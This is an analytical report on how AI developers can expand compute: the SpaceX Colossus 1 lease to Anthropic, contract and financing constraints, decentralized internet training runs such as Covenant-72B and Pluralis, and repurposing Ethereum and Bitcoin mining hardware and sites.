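| Agreement | When announced | When the capacity arrives |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Colossus 1 | May 2026 | May to June 2026 |
| Fluidstack, a $50 billion program of American data centers | November 2025 | First racks by August 2026, more through 2027 |
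| Amazon, up to 5 gigawatts | April 2026 | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom, 5 gigawatts | April 2026 | From 2027 |

Colossus 1 provides about 0.3 gigawatts, a third as much as Amazon's first installment. The lease mattered because it added capacity in the summer, when Anthropic was turning customers away, but it will matter much less by the end of the year.

### What SpaceXAI gave up

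The lease moved chips from SpaceXAI to Anthropic without increasing their combined total. Colossus 1 held nearly half of the 615,000 H100e that SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. By those figures, Anthropic went from having about twice as much compute as SpaceXAI to nearly five times as much. If compute grows fourfold a year, SpaceXAI would need almost six months to replace what it gave up, while Anthropic gained the equivalent of two months' growth.

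Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called the lease "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. He argued that no company trying to stay at the frontier gives up capacity for training or inference.

SpaceX described the lease as a way to earn money from capacity that would otherwise sit idle. If it had no use for the chips, SpaceXAI lost little and the world's usable supply of computing power grew. But Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX also told investors it needed far more AI chips than it could get. Both statements can be true if the older chips at Colossus 1 were poorly suited to training Grok and SpaceXAI wanted newer ones. Neither company has published how busy the site was before the lease, so outsiders can't tell how much of the leased capacity SpaceXAI would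 otherwise have used.

SpaceX has since rented capacity to other developers. Google pays about $920 million a month, and Reflection AI, a startup, agreed to pay $150 million a month for chips at Colossus 2 from July, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks Multibillion-Dollar Computing Deal With Reflection* (2026). A chip rented to one customer is unavailable to the others and to Grok, so SpaceX can supply them all only by building more capacity. Musk plans to have over a million GPUs at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026.

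The Colossus 1 lease moved one leading developer ahead of another without increasing the leading developers' combined compute. That total would have grown if Anthropic had rented the same number of chips from a cloud company that had used them for recommender systems or small AI startups.

The lease was also easy to observe only because both companies wanted to sell shares. SpaceX hasn't named Anthropic in a filing since June, and the size of the later expansion is known from Anthropic's documents.

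### Long contracts and short leases

Most AI computing capacity is rented for years at a time. The owner of a data center borrows heavily to build it, and lenders want to know that someone will pay to use it. A buyer who signs for five or ten years gets priority and a lower price but has to pay even if it no longer needs the chips. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon, which runs until 2036, and Google, which runs until 2033, require minimum payments regardless of use. Anthropic can leave an agreement only if the supplier seriously breaks it.

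Anthropic told investors that it buys short-term compute when demand exceeds what it has, and that this usually costs more per unit. The SpaceX lease falls between short-term and long-term rental, because it has a three-year term but either side can end it within months.

This flexibility makes a lease a weak basis for a rapid advance in AI. If SpaceXAI discovered a method that needed huge amounts of compute, it could give notice and have its chips back 90 days later, just when Anthropic most wanted to keep them. Taking them back has become more expensive, however, because SpaceX would lose a customer that provides a third of its revenue. SpaceX told American securities regulators that, given the shortage of capacity, it could "easily" find other customers if Anthropic left. But it would earn no rent from chips that it used for Grok.

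How much capacity is uncommitted at any time is hard to determine, since cloud companies publish their signed orders and not their free machines. A simple model shows why it is probably little. Suppose an owner rents out each chip for n years as soon as it is installed, and the stock of chips multiplies by g each year. The share of today's chips whose contracts end within the next year is then

share = g^−(n−1) − g^−n

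The table applies this to the 12 to 16 million H100e that were running at the end of 2025, with threefold annual growth:

| Contract length | Share that becomes free within a year | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 8 to 11 million |
| 3 years | 7% | 0.9 to 1.2 million |
| 5 years | 0.8% | 100,000 to 130,000 |

Long contracts tie up almost all capacity, because most chips are new and few contracts are old enough to expire. If contracts lasted three years, Colossus 1 would equal a quarter to a third of the capacity that comes free in a year, and the chips on offer would be the oldest ones. Hourly rentals add to this supply, while companies such as Meta reduce it by keeping most of their chips for their own use. A developer that wants several hundred thousand running chips at once will rarely find them on the open market, so it usually has to persuade a current user to give them up.

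### Why a large buyer pays more

GPU-hour prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. A budget that could rent 1 million H100e at the start of the year could rent only about 770,000 after the increase. Higher prices normally encourage producers to supply more, but factories and data centers can't expand output within a few months. Until they do, higher prices can only move existing chips to buyers who value them more.

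Demand for AI agents was already close to what the world's chips could handle. Epoch AI estimates that software engineers who use AI daily would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second if they all used it as heavily as employees at Meta or some engineers at Apple. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest racks could together generate only about 500 million tokens a second for agents, though as many as 20 billion for shorter requests. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest why prices rose when agents became popular.

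A large buyer also raises the price it pays. Suppose a developer rents 1 million H100e by the hour at $3 each and can get another 100,000 only by offering $3.30, which all its other suppliers then demand too. Its bill rises from $3 million an hour to $3.63 million, so the additional chips effectively cost $6.30 each per hour, nearly twice the new market price. Long contracts protect a developer from this by fixing the price of its existing chips, but only until the contracts must be renewed.

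Some owners may refuse to lease their compute at almost any price. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell compute to Anthropic while developing competing products, and Anthropic warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". To depend less on its competitors, Anthropic is now arranging to lease hardware and buildings through other partners, with rent payments of $125.2 billion over five years. That hardware still has to be installed, so these arrangements can't replace a quick lease of existing computing power.

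Renting from a rival can also depend on personal relations. Earlier in 2026 Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". After spending time with its team he wrote that "no one set off my evil detector", and the lease went ahead. A developer can't count on a rival changing its mind when chips are scarce.

### Money or chips

Anthropic was limited more by its supply of chips than by money. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, and customers wanted more than it could supply. It also made its first operating profit, of close to $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic therefore had good reason to rent more capacity if it could find it, even at SpaceX's prices.

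Investors have also been willing to finance new hardware. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the data center program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders provided $34.5 billion for Google's TPU chips and $15.2 billion for five data centers, nearly $50 billion in total.

To raise the larger sum, the lenders and suppliers set up a separate company that borrows the money, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money by selling the chips, and Broadcom, which helps make them, has promised to cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. Investors also bought the other $4.5 billion, which lacks this protection and pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes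 that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading developers' compute.

That conclusion applies less well to renting chips that are already running. A lender can accept new racks and a five-year contract as security, but a lease that can be ended on 90 days' notice offers neither. Anthropic has to pay the rent from its revenue or from shareholders' investment. At full delivery, SpaceX's rent of $3.1 billion a month will equal 80% of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the second quarter, although revenue has probably grown since.

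Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, more than twice that revenue. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters reported in September that about 80% of the $518 billion Anthropic then expected to spend over a decade was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the commitments could severely reduce Anthropic's margins if demand slows.

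Whether a developer is limited first by money or by a lack of willing owners depends on how much it wants to rent. For a site the size of Colossus 1, the main difficulty was finding a willing owner. If Anthropic had about 2.4 million H100e in mid-2026, renting as many again at $3 to $4.50 an hour each would have cost $63 billion to $94 billion a year, well above its annualized revenue of $46 billion that quarter. Renting them for only three months would have cost $16 billion to $23 billion, which it could have afforded only with a lot of help from investors. It would also have needed owners willing to rent out 2.4 million H100e for a single quarter, about eight times what it got at Colossus 1.

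## Home computers: Folding@home and models trained over the internet

A developer that can't persuade other companies to give up their chips could ask the public instead. Many people own a computer with a graphics card (GPU) made for video games, and these cards can do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips. Volunteers have pooled their computers before, in projects such as Folding@home, which has simulated how proteins move since 2000 to help researchers understand diseases and find drugs.

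When Folding@home turned to the coronavirus in 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021, *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*). At the beginning of March it ran at about 0.1 exaFLOPS, or 10¹⁷ operations per second (HotHardware, *Folding@home Flexes 470 PetaFLOPS Compute, Surpassing Top Supercomputers In COVID-19 Research Push*). By April 13 it had reached 2.4 exaFLOPS, a 24-fold increase in about six weeks. TechPowerUp's *Folding@Home Surpasses 2.4 Exaflops* (2020) adds that researchers were rushing to prepare enough simulations for the new machines.

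The project could grow this fast because the volunteers' machines never had to work together. Its researchers divide a long simulation into "work units" that a computer can finish alone. The computer contacts the project's servers only at the beginning and end of a unit, which takes tens of minutes to a few days. A volunteer who switches off a machine delays only the unit it was working on.

Training a model is different because the chips have to combine their results after each batch of data before starting the next. In a data center they do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. In ordinary training, one slow or missing machine holds up all the others.

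### Folding@home's speed in H100s

The most quoted figure for Folding@home's peak, 2.43×10¹⁸ FLOP per second, may be too high. Zimmerman and colleagues give a conservative estimate of 1.01×10¹⁸, reached when about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores were running simulations. They counted only devices active within a three-day window and assumed that each was slower than a pre-2015 card. The project's website counted devices over a longer period, so its totals could include machines that were no longer taking part.

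Even the higher figure equals surprisingly few modern AI chips, though the number depends on the precision of the arithmetic:

| Precision | H100's peak speed (operations per second) | H100s needed to match 2.43×10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | 1,200 |
| 16-bit | 989 trillion | 2,500 |
| 32-bit, without the H100's special AI circuits | 67 trillion | 36,000 |

Protein simulations mostly use 32-bit numbers, so the last row is the fairest comparison for the work the volunteers' devices did. AI training does most of its arithmetic with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and for that a million volunteers' devices would have matched perhaps 1,200 to 2,500 H100s. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because some of the volunteers' newer cards could also work faster at lower precision. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s.

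Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar in scale to the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. This assumes the machines would sustain the full 2.43×10¹⁸ FLOP per second throughout training. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a 2026 run in which graphics cards connected over the internet averaged 24% of their peak speed. At 24% of its peak, a network the size of Folding@home would perform about 5×10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days.

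### 5,000 years of waiting, and how to shorten it

A home internet connection typically uploads about 60 megabits per second, thousands of times less than the links between servers in a data center can carry. Epoch AI shows what this means for a model of 671 billion parameters, the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. In the simplest method, data parallelism, every participant has a complete copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others after each batch. Sending and receiving one 32-bit number per parameter takes

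2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Training on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would last around 5,000 years.

The most important remedy is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, participants start with identical copies of the model and train them separately for many steps. Each participant then sends the total change in its copy, and the system averages these changes to update the model from which everyone continues. The copies become different between exchanges, but the researchers found that participants could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. Exchanging updates 500 times less often would reduce the 5,000 years to 10.

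Participants can also send smaller updates. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Participants stored the unsent changes and added most of them to the next update, so a small change that kept recurring eventually grew large enough to send.

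Exchanging updates every 500 steps with this compression would cut the 10 years to about 25 days. However, Lidin and colleagues exchanged updates every 30 steps, and at that rate the larger model would still need about 14 months. Neither figure includes the time each participant needs to download everyone else's compressed updates, which grows with the number of participants.

Downloading updates already takes noticeable time for a model with 72 billion parameters. One compressed update for a model of this size is about 2 gigabytes, so a participant that downloads 20 of them at 500 megabits per second needs more than ten minutes. Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds for the whole exchange at that speed. This would be possible only if the links were several times faster, so the paper's "Mb/s" may mean megabytes per second.

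Participants can also save time by exchanging data while training continues. *Streaming DiLoCo*, a later version of the method, does this by exchanging different parts of the model in turn. Epoch AI reports that this, together with fewer exchanges and 4-bit updates, reduces the load on the connection about a hundredfold compared with the simplest method.

### Splitting the model among machines

Home computers also have too little memory to train large models, and none of these methods solves that. Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a single gaming card with 24 gigabytes can train a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters. One copy of the 671-billion-parameter model would need around 450 such cards.

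The cards can share a copy of the model through pipeline parallelism, with each holding only a few layers. But the intermediate results each machine sends to the next are a lot of data to move over the internet. Pluralis, a company that develops software for internet training, puts them at tens to hundreds of megabytes for each pass.

Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis trained a model split across several machines. At each handover between machines, a sequence of 4,096 tokens produces 5,120 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, those numbers total 336 megabits, which would take 1.7 seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. The machines in the middle of the model needed only about 0.28 seconds for their calculations, so they would have been idle most of the time. Pluralis therefore designed the model so that a hundredth as much data could carry the same information. During the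 training run, communication took a median of 0.14 seconds per sequence, about half as long as the calculations.

A connection that is too slow for a small model can be fast enough for a large one, if enough machines are available to run it. This is because, as Epoch AI explains, doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data the machines must send but quadruples the arithmetic they must do.

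Splitting a model also makes it more fragile, because training stops if any layer has no machine holding it. Pluralis gave each group of layers to about 15 machines, and the software sent each piece of text to a working one. Every 20 steps, the machines holding the same layers averaged 5% of their parameters, so averaging all of them took 400 steps. When a large group of participants left at once, the model's error rose but recovered within a few thousand steps.

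Strangers can also send useless or harmful updates. In the Covenant-72B run, a central checker tested a sample of updates on small amounts of data. It compared how much each update improved the model on its sender's assigned data and on other data, which helped expose participants who copied someone else's work. Pluralis checked that newcomers ran unmodified software, and it removed machines that repeatedly failed to exchange their parameters.

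### The price of slow links

DiLoCo becomes less efficient as more participants train separate copies. Epoch AI reports that going from one node to eight has the same effect on the model as dividing its training compute by 1.5. Here a node can be a single computer or a whole data center. If every further eightfold increase costs as much again, the compute needed to reach a given performance grows by a factor of

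penalty = 1.5^(ln n / ln 8)

where n is the number of nodes.

| Nodes | Penalty | Ordinary nodes that would do as much |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5x | 5 |
| 100 | 2.5x | 41 |
| 1,000 | 3.8x | 260 |
| 10,000 | 6.0x | 1,700 |

The sixfold penalty in the last row is what Epoch AI calls a naive estimate. The estimate extends a trend measured on a handful of nodes to more than a thousand times as many, so it could easily be too high or too low.

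Splitting each copy of the model across several computers may reduce the penalty, because the penalty comes from the number of separate copies. If 450 home computers share each copy, 10,000 of them hold only 22 copies, and the same formula gives a factor of 1.8. However, the machines would calculate more slowly. In the Pluralis run, they processed 63% as much text per unit of peak speed as a conventional cluster of H100s.

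### Which runs used home computers

The term *decentralized training* covers training on very different hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that connect their own data centers from communities that train over the internet. The communities don't always use home computers, and several of the best-known runs used servers full of data-center GPUs.

| Run | Model and training data | Compute (FLOP) | Machines |
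|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6×10²² | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups |
| INTELLECT-2, 2025 | 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning | Unknown | More than 800 nodes |
| Node0-7.5B, September 2025 | 7.5 billion parameters, 37 billion tokens | 2×10²¹ | More than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 5×10²³ | About 135 B200s at a time |
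| Pluralis-8B, June 2026 | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 3×10²² | About 60 outside machines at a time and 44 of Pluralis's own |
| Pluralis-13B, September 2026 | 13 billion parameters, 62 billion tokens | 5×10²¹ | Home GPUs, cloud servers and small commercial operators |

The compute for Node0, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-13B follows from the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token.

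The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo and 8-bit updates. Participants trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 or 8 minutes exchanging updates. Prime Intellect chose who could take part, and all the GPUs were H100s. The run therefore showed that distant servers could train a model together, but it did not test whether home computers could.

For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect improved an existing model with asynchronous reinforcement learning, which suits slow connections. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the model. At 16 bits per parameter, the model alone takes up 64 gigabytes, more than any gaming card can hold. Small models fit on home machines more easily. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes how a group of consumer Macs on home connections raised a model's success rate on unseen tasks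 from 29% to 63%.

Covenant-72B is by far the largest run in the table. Anyone could join, and the organizers paid participants through a system built on the Bittensor blockchain, but each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-center chips of the same generation as the GB200. On average, 17 participants contributed at a time, with combined computing power of around 340 H100e. At least 70 contributed at some point during the run.

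The finished model is about as good as a conventionally trained one of similar size from 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, it got 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it got 80.6%, compared with LLaMA-2's 84.3%. LLaMA-2 had trained on nearly twice as many tokens, so training over the internet probably wasn't the only reason for the lower score. INTELLECT-1 got only 32.7% on MMLU. Lidin and colleagues also tested Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that the company Nous Research trained over the internet, and it scored no better than guessing.

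Pluralis has come closest to training on home computers. Its 7.5-billion-parameter model used over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs, according to Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. For the 8-billion-parameter run, Avraham and colleagues allowed consumer cards, workstation cards and one type of data-center card, the L40S. The most powerful gaming cards, Nvidia's RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, made up 55% of the 330 outside machines.

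Many of those gaming cards were probably not in homes. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory, and few home computers have even 128. The median download speed was 703 megabits per second. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* confirms that its runs combine home GPUs with rented cloud servers and machines from small operators who sell GPU time. By the end of the 8B run, the most common card among the outside machines was the L40S, a data-center card.

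Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. On May 19, 2026, when outsiders were just beginning to join, its own machines provided 92% of the total. Later in the run, the share was probably around 56%, assuming all of its machines were equally fast. Only Pluralis's machines held the beginning and end of the model, where the company wanted stable participants. All the machines together had the peak 16-bit speed of about 40 H100s. A data center with 100,000 H100e, running at 40% utilization, could have done the 40-day run in under seven minutes.

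### How many gaming cards could help

According to Second Thoughts, factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT. If they kept up that pace and each chip stays in use for four years, there are about 400 million in use worldwide. Most are too weak to be of much use. Pluralis required cards with 24 gigabytes of memory, which only the most expensive gaming models have. If 2% of the chips meet this requirement, that leaves about 8 million.

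The outside machines in the Pluralis run averaged about 0.3 times the 16-bit speed of an H100, so 8 million similar cards would be equivalent to up to 2.4 million H100s. That is more than OpenAI's fleet of about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. But a developer could use only a small fraction of the cards.

Folding@home gives some idea of how willing the owners would be. Its highest reported count of GPUs, 435,563 in Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Network Breaks the ExaFLOP Barrier In Fight Against Coronavirus*, was about 0.1% of a stock of 400 million. People joined during a pandemic to help find treatments, and fewer might volunteer for an AI company. Owners of expensive cards might join more readily than others, though, and payment could attract many more. The table compares volunteers at Folding@home's rate with a paid network that attracts 10% of suitable owners:

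| Step | Volunteers | Paid network |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips in use | 400 million | 400 million |
| Enough memory (2%) | 8 million | 8 million |
| Fast enough connection (25%) | 2 million | 2 million |
| Willing owner (0.1% or 10%) | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Running at a given moment (50%) | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Value in H100s, at 0.3 per card | 300 | 30,000 |

These numbers are illustrative assumptions, except for chip production, Folding@home's participation rate and the speed per card. Home internet connections are a serious obstacle because Pluralis required a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds, and many home connections that download this fast upload far more slowly. People also use their computers for games and switch them off at night.

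A developer could accept far more cards by lowering the memory requirement and giving each machine fewer layers. Each piece of text would then have to pass through more machines, and the slower cards would add little speed. Averaging parameters among more machines also causes problems. Avraham and colleagues decided against adding machines at the end of their model, even though that part was slowing down the rest, because more copies could have diverged and slowed learning.

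A leading developer would gain little computing power this way. Even with no loss of efficiency, adding 30,000 H100s to OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would have increased its compute by less than 2%, or about what it would add in five days if its compute were growing fourfold a year. If the developer used DiLoCo, it would also have to give every participant a complete copy of its newest model. Pluralis avoids this by giving outsiders only part of a model, and it has proposed a way to keep them from reassembling the whole, but a company that guards its models closely might not want to rely on that protection.

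### Can internet training catch up?

Companies that develop ways to train models over the internet are optimistic about it. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that nothing fundamental prevents volunteers from training AI models together. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* argues that the growing amount of underused hardware would let people train models without a large investment. Pluralis also hopes to give participants a financial reason to join. Because no single participant holds the complete model, the contributors could own it together and share its earnings.

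Epoch AI largely agrees about the technology. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic methods for saving bandwidth, so Epoch AI sees several ways to make that run's approach work for much larger models. Sending only a quarter of the numbers in each update, at 4 bits each, would allow a model eight times larger. A model that size would also need eight times as much training data, so the run could use about 64 times as much compute. Researchers haven't yet tested many of the methods together at this scale, and Epoch AI expects some to fail.

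Epoch AI doubts that training runs over the internet can gather enough chips to match the largest conventional runs. In December 2025, the largest internet runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional ones. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading conventional runs, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. To judge whether that was realistic, Epoch AI looked at Folding@home and at Bitcoin, whose network has about $30 billion of equipment. It concluded that internet training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, but were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

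The runs completed in 2026 support that conclusion. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect described in a report 15 months earlier. Compute therefore grew about fivefold a year, no faster than in conventional training, so the gap didn't shrink. Pluralis's two runs in 2026 were smaller than INTELLECT-1. There have been so few runs that two or three larger projects could change the trend.

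The gap in speed may also be wider than Epoch AI estimated. It put Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, at 9×10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data center. But the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues published imply about 7×10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the Covenant-72B run, which is more than 4,000 times slower than the data center. Folding@home's peak speed was about 35 times that of the Covenant-72B run.

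The Pluralis run drew strong interest for its size, but far less than Folding@home. Its 60 places for outsiders filled within two days, and people kept applying until the run ended. Over 40 days, Pluralis received requests to join from 612 different internet addresses and admitted 208 of them. If every applicant had brought one typical card, they would have added the equivalent of about 180 H100s.

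Data-center GPUs offer more room for growth, because some are idle for long periods and a few hundred can outperform thousands of home computers. Covenant-72B became so much larger than the Pluralis models by using these GPUs. But developers already rent from the same stock of chips, so a network has to outbid other users. It can add to the world's usable compute only by using the chips when nobody else wants them.

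## Cryptocurrency mining: Ethereum's graphics cards and Bitcoin's sites

Cryptocurrencies pay people to run hardware and have attracted far more of it than Folding@home did with volunteers. A miner's computer makes huge numbers of guesses at the answer to a puzzle. Whoever guesses correctly adds the next list of transactions to the currency's ledger and receives new coins. The guesses don't depend on each other, so mining computers, like those in Folding@home, don't need fast links to each other.

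Whether mining hardware can work on AI depends on the currency. Bitcoin miners use chips that can mine only Bitcoin and related coins (McDonald, 2021, *Ethereum Emissions*). The chips make guesses by running one fixed function, called a hash, and their circuits can't multiply the large tables of numbers that make up a neural network. Bitcoin's network makes nearly a billion trillion guesses per second, but developers can't use any of that computing power for AI.

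Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used a mining puzzle that needed a lot of memory, which suited graphics cards. On September 15, 2022, it stopped using miners in a change called the Merge. Mining Ethereum had been the main way to earn money from millions of cards, and their owners suddenly had to find another use for them.

### The cards that Ethereum released

Nobody counted the graphics cards that mined Ethereum, so the available figures are estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) put the network's speed at about 900 trillion guesses per second, equivalent to 9.5 million of Nvidia's RTX 3080 cards. Many cards were slower, so the true number was probably closer to 20 million. The same site's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divided the miners' spending by the average price of a card,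 which gives about 14 million cards bought between late 2020 and early 2022.

An RTX 3080 can perform about 60 trillion 16-bit operations per second in training, or 6% of an H100's peak. By that measure, 9.5 million RTX 3080s would equal about 570,000 H100s, over five times what OpenAI had at the end of 2023. The real total was lower because mining speed depends mainly on a card's memory, so miners also used cards less suited to AI. AMD's RX 580, for example, was popular with miners but has no special circuits for AI arithmetic.

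Many owners first tried mining other coins. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023), in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, measured how much mining power those coins gained. A tracker quoted by dshr (2022), in *The Power of Ethereum's Merge*, gives a figure for the time in between:

| Time after the Merge | Share of Ethereum's mining power on other coins | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First day | At least 41% | Kiffer and colleagues |
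| One month | 23% | Tracker quoted by dshr |
| Over five months | At least 12% | Kiffer and colleagues |

Most Ethereum miners who switched to other coins after the Merge soon gave up because those coins paid too little. An RTX 3090 earned about $2.80 a day before the Merge. Right afterwards, it earned about $0.65 a day and used $0.80 of electricity, according to Tom's Hardware. Some miners kept going at a loss because they hoped prices would rise, wanted the heat or believed in the project, according to Kiffer and colleagues.

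The other owners switched their cards off, sold them or looked for other work. Many had sold early, since Ethereum's developers had announced the change long before. In *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, Harper reports that prices for three popular Nvidia cards fell by about 60% in the year to August 2022. He expected individual miners who didn't switch to another coin to sell or scrap their cards, and thought industrial miners might use theirs for high-performance computing.

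### Why few of the cards went to AI

Bitpro, which resells miners' equipment, estimated that only 5% to 15% of the cards could be repurposed for AI and similar work, according to Bloomberg's *AI Needs Specialized Processors. Crypto Miners Say They Have Them* (2023). Most of the suitable cards belonged to a few miners who had bought high-end chips during the boom because cheaper ones had sold out.

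The main problem with using mining cards for AI was memory. In data McDonald collected in late 2021, the most common Nvidia and AMD mining cards had 8 gigabytes. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough to train a model of 500 million parameters. Most of the mining power came from machines with about six cards, which together had enough memory to train a model of 3 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020.

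The cards also had slow connections. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *AI Needs Specialized Processors. Crypto Miners Say They Have Them* recalled that miners gave each card a single data lane, while a gaming computer normally provides sixteen. The comment is weak evidence, but it is plausible because a mining card only has to receive a puzzle and return an answer, so miners had no reason to pay for faster links. An owner could move the cards to better computers, but would have to buy those computers and a network to join them.

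Mining companies that tried to sell computing power for AI earned little at first. The Canadian miner HIVE Digital Technologies set out to turn 38,000 Nvidia cards into a cloud service, according to the company's *HIVE's Evolution Continues with GPU Cloud Venture*. Bloomberg reports that HIVE hoped to increase its AI computing revenue tenfold, to $10 million in 2024. Spread over all 38,000 cards, that target was about 72 cents per card per day, compared with the $2.30 a day that an RTX 3080 had earned from Ethereum.

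CoreWeave did much better, but with new chips. It was once the largest Ethereum miner in the United States, according to Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud*, and was already renting chips to AI customers before the Merge. The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum, but its post-Merge AI focus now has it* (2025) reports that mining provided 61% of the company's $15.8 million revenue in 2022. In 2024 its revenue was $1.9 billion and it spent $8.7 billion on property, equipment and software, according to TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Reports $1.9B AI Revenue in IPO with 62% Margin* (2025). That spending exceeded the value of all the Ethereum miners' cards just before the Merge, which Luxor, a mining services company, had put at $7.9 billion.

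The Merge is an imperfect test because it happened about eleven weeks before ChatGPT launched, when AI companies were not yet desperate for chips. A similar release of graphics cards today would attract more buyers. However, demand had already risen sharply by May 2023, when Bitpro made its estimate, and higher demand would not increase the cards' memory.

If 5% to 15% of the network's computing power was usable, it would have equaled at most 30,000 to 85,000 H100s. Adding that to OpenAI's 103,000 at the end of 2023 would have provided the same increase as two to five months of fourfold annual growth. OpenAI would first have had to collect the cards from their owners and work out how to train on them. By the end of 2025, the same cards would have increased its computing power by at most 5%.

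The electricity and rack space that Ethereum miners had used were easier to reuse. Bitcoin's computing power rose by about 20% soon after the Merge, and dshr concluded that Bitcoin miners had taken over more than half of the electricity. That is probably too high, because cooler weather also let Bitcoin miners run more machines. Ethan Vera of Luxor attributed only about 4% of Bitcoin's computing power to the shift, which would have used roughly a tenth of the freed electricity.

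### Turning a Bitcoin mine into an AI data center

Bitcoin miners have land, grid connections, substations and some cooling equipment, but no chips useful for AI. A developer that takes over a mining site doesn't have to wait for a new power connection, the least predictable stage of building a data center.

The largest early example involves Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner that went bankrupt in 2022. In June 2024 it agreed to provide CoreWeave with 200 megawatts for 12 years, converting some of its existing infrastructure for AI. Expansions in October 2024 and February 2025 brought the agreement to about 590 megawatts at six sites, according to The Block. Core Scientific expected $10.2 billion in revenue over the 12 years, or about $1.4 million per megawatt per year.

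The six sites could power about 550,000 H100e at the 900 to 1,000 H100e per megawatt typical of OpenAI's fleet and Colossus 1. That is nearly a third of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. CoreWeave still has to get those chips from the same factories that supply everyone else.

The contracts grew from 200 to 590 megawatts in eight months, but the sites still have to be converted for AI chips after the contracts are signed. Conversion probably takes between five and a half months and nearly two years. Colossus 1 doubled in size in the shorter time with its building and power already in place, and the largest new sites take the longer. A mine that needs little work could be ready in well under a year, while one that needs a new building might save only the time spent waiting for power.

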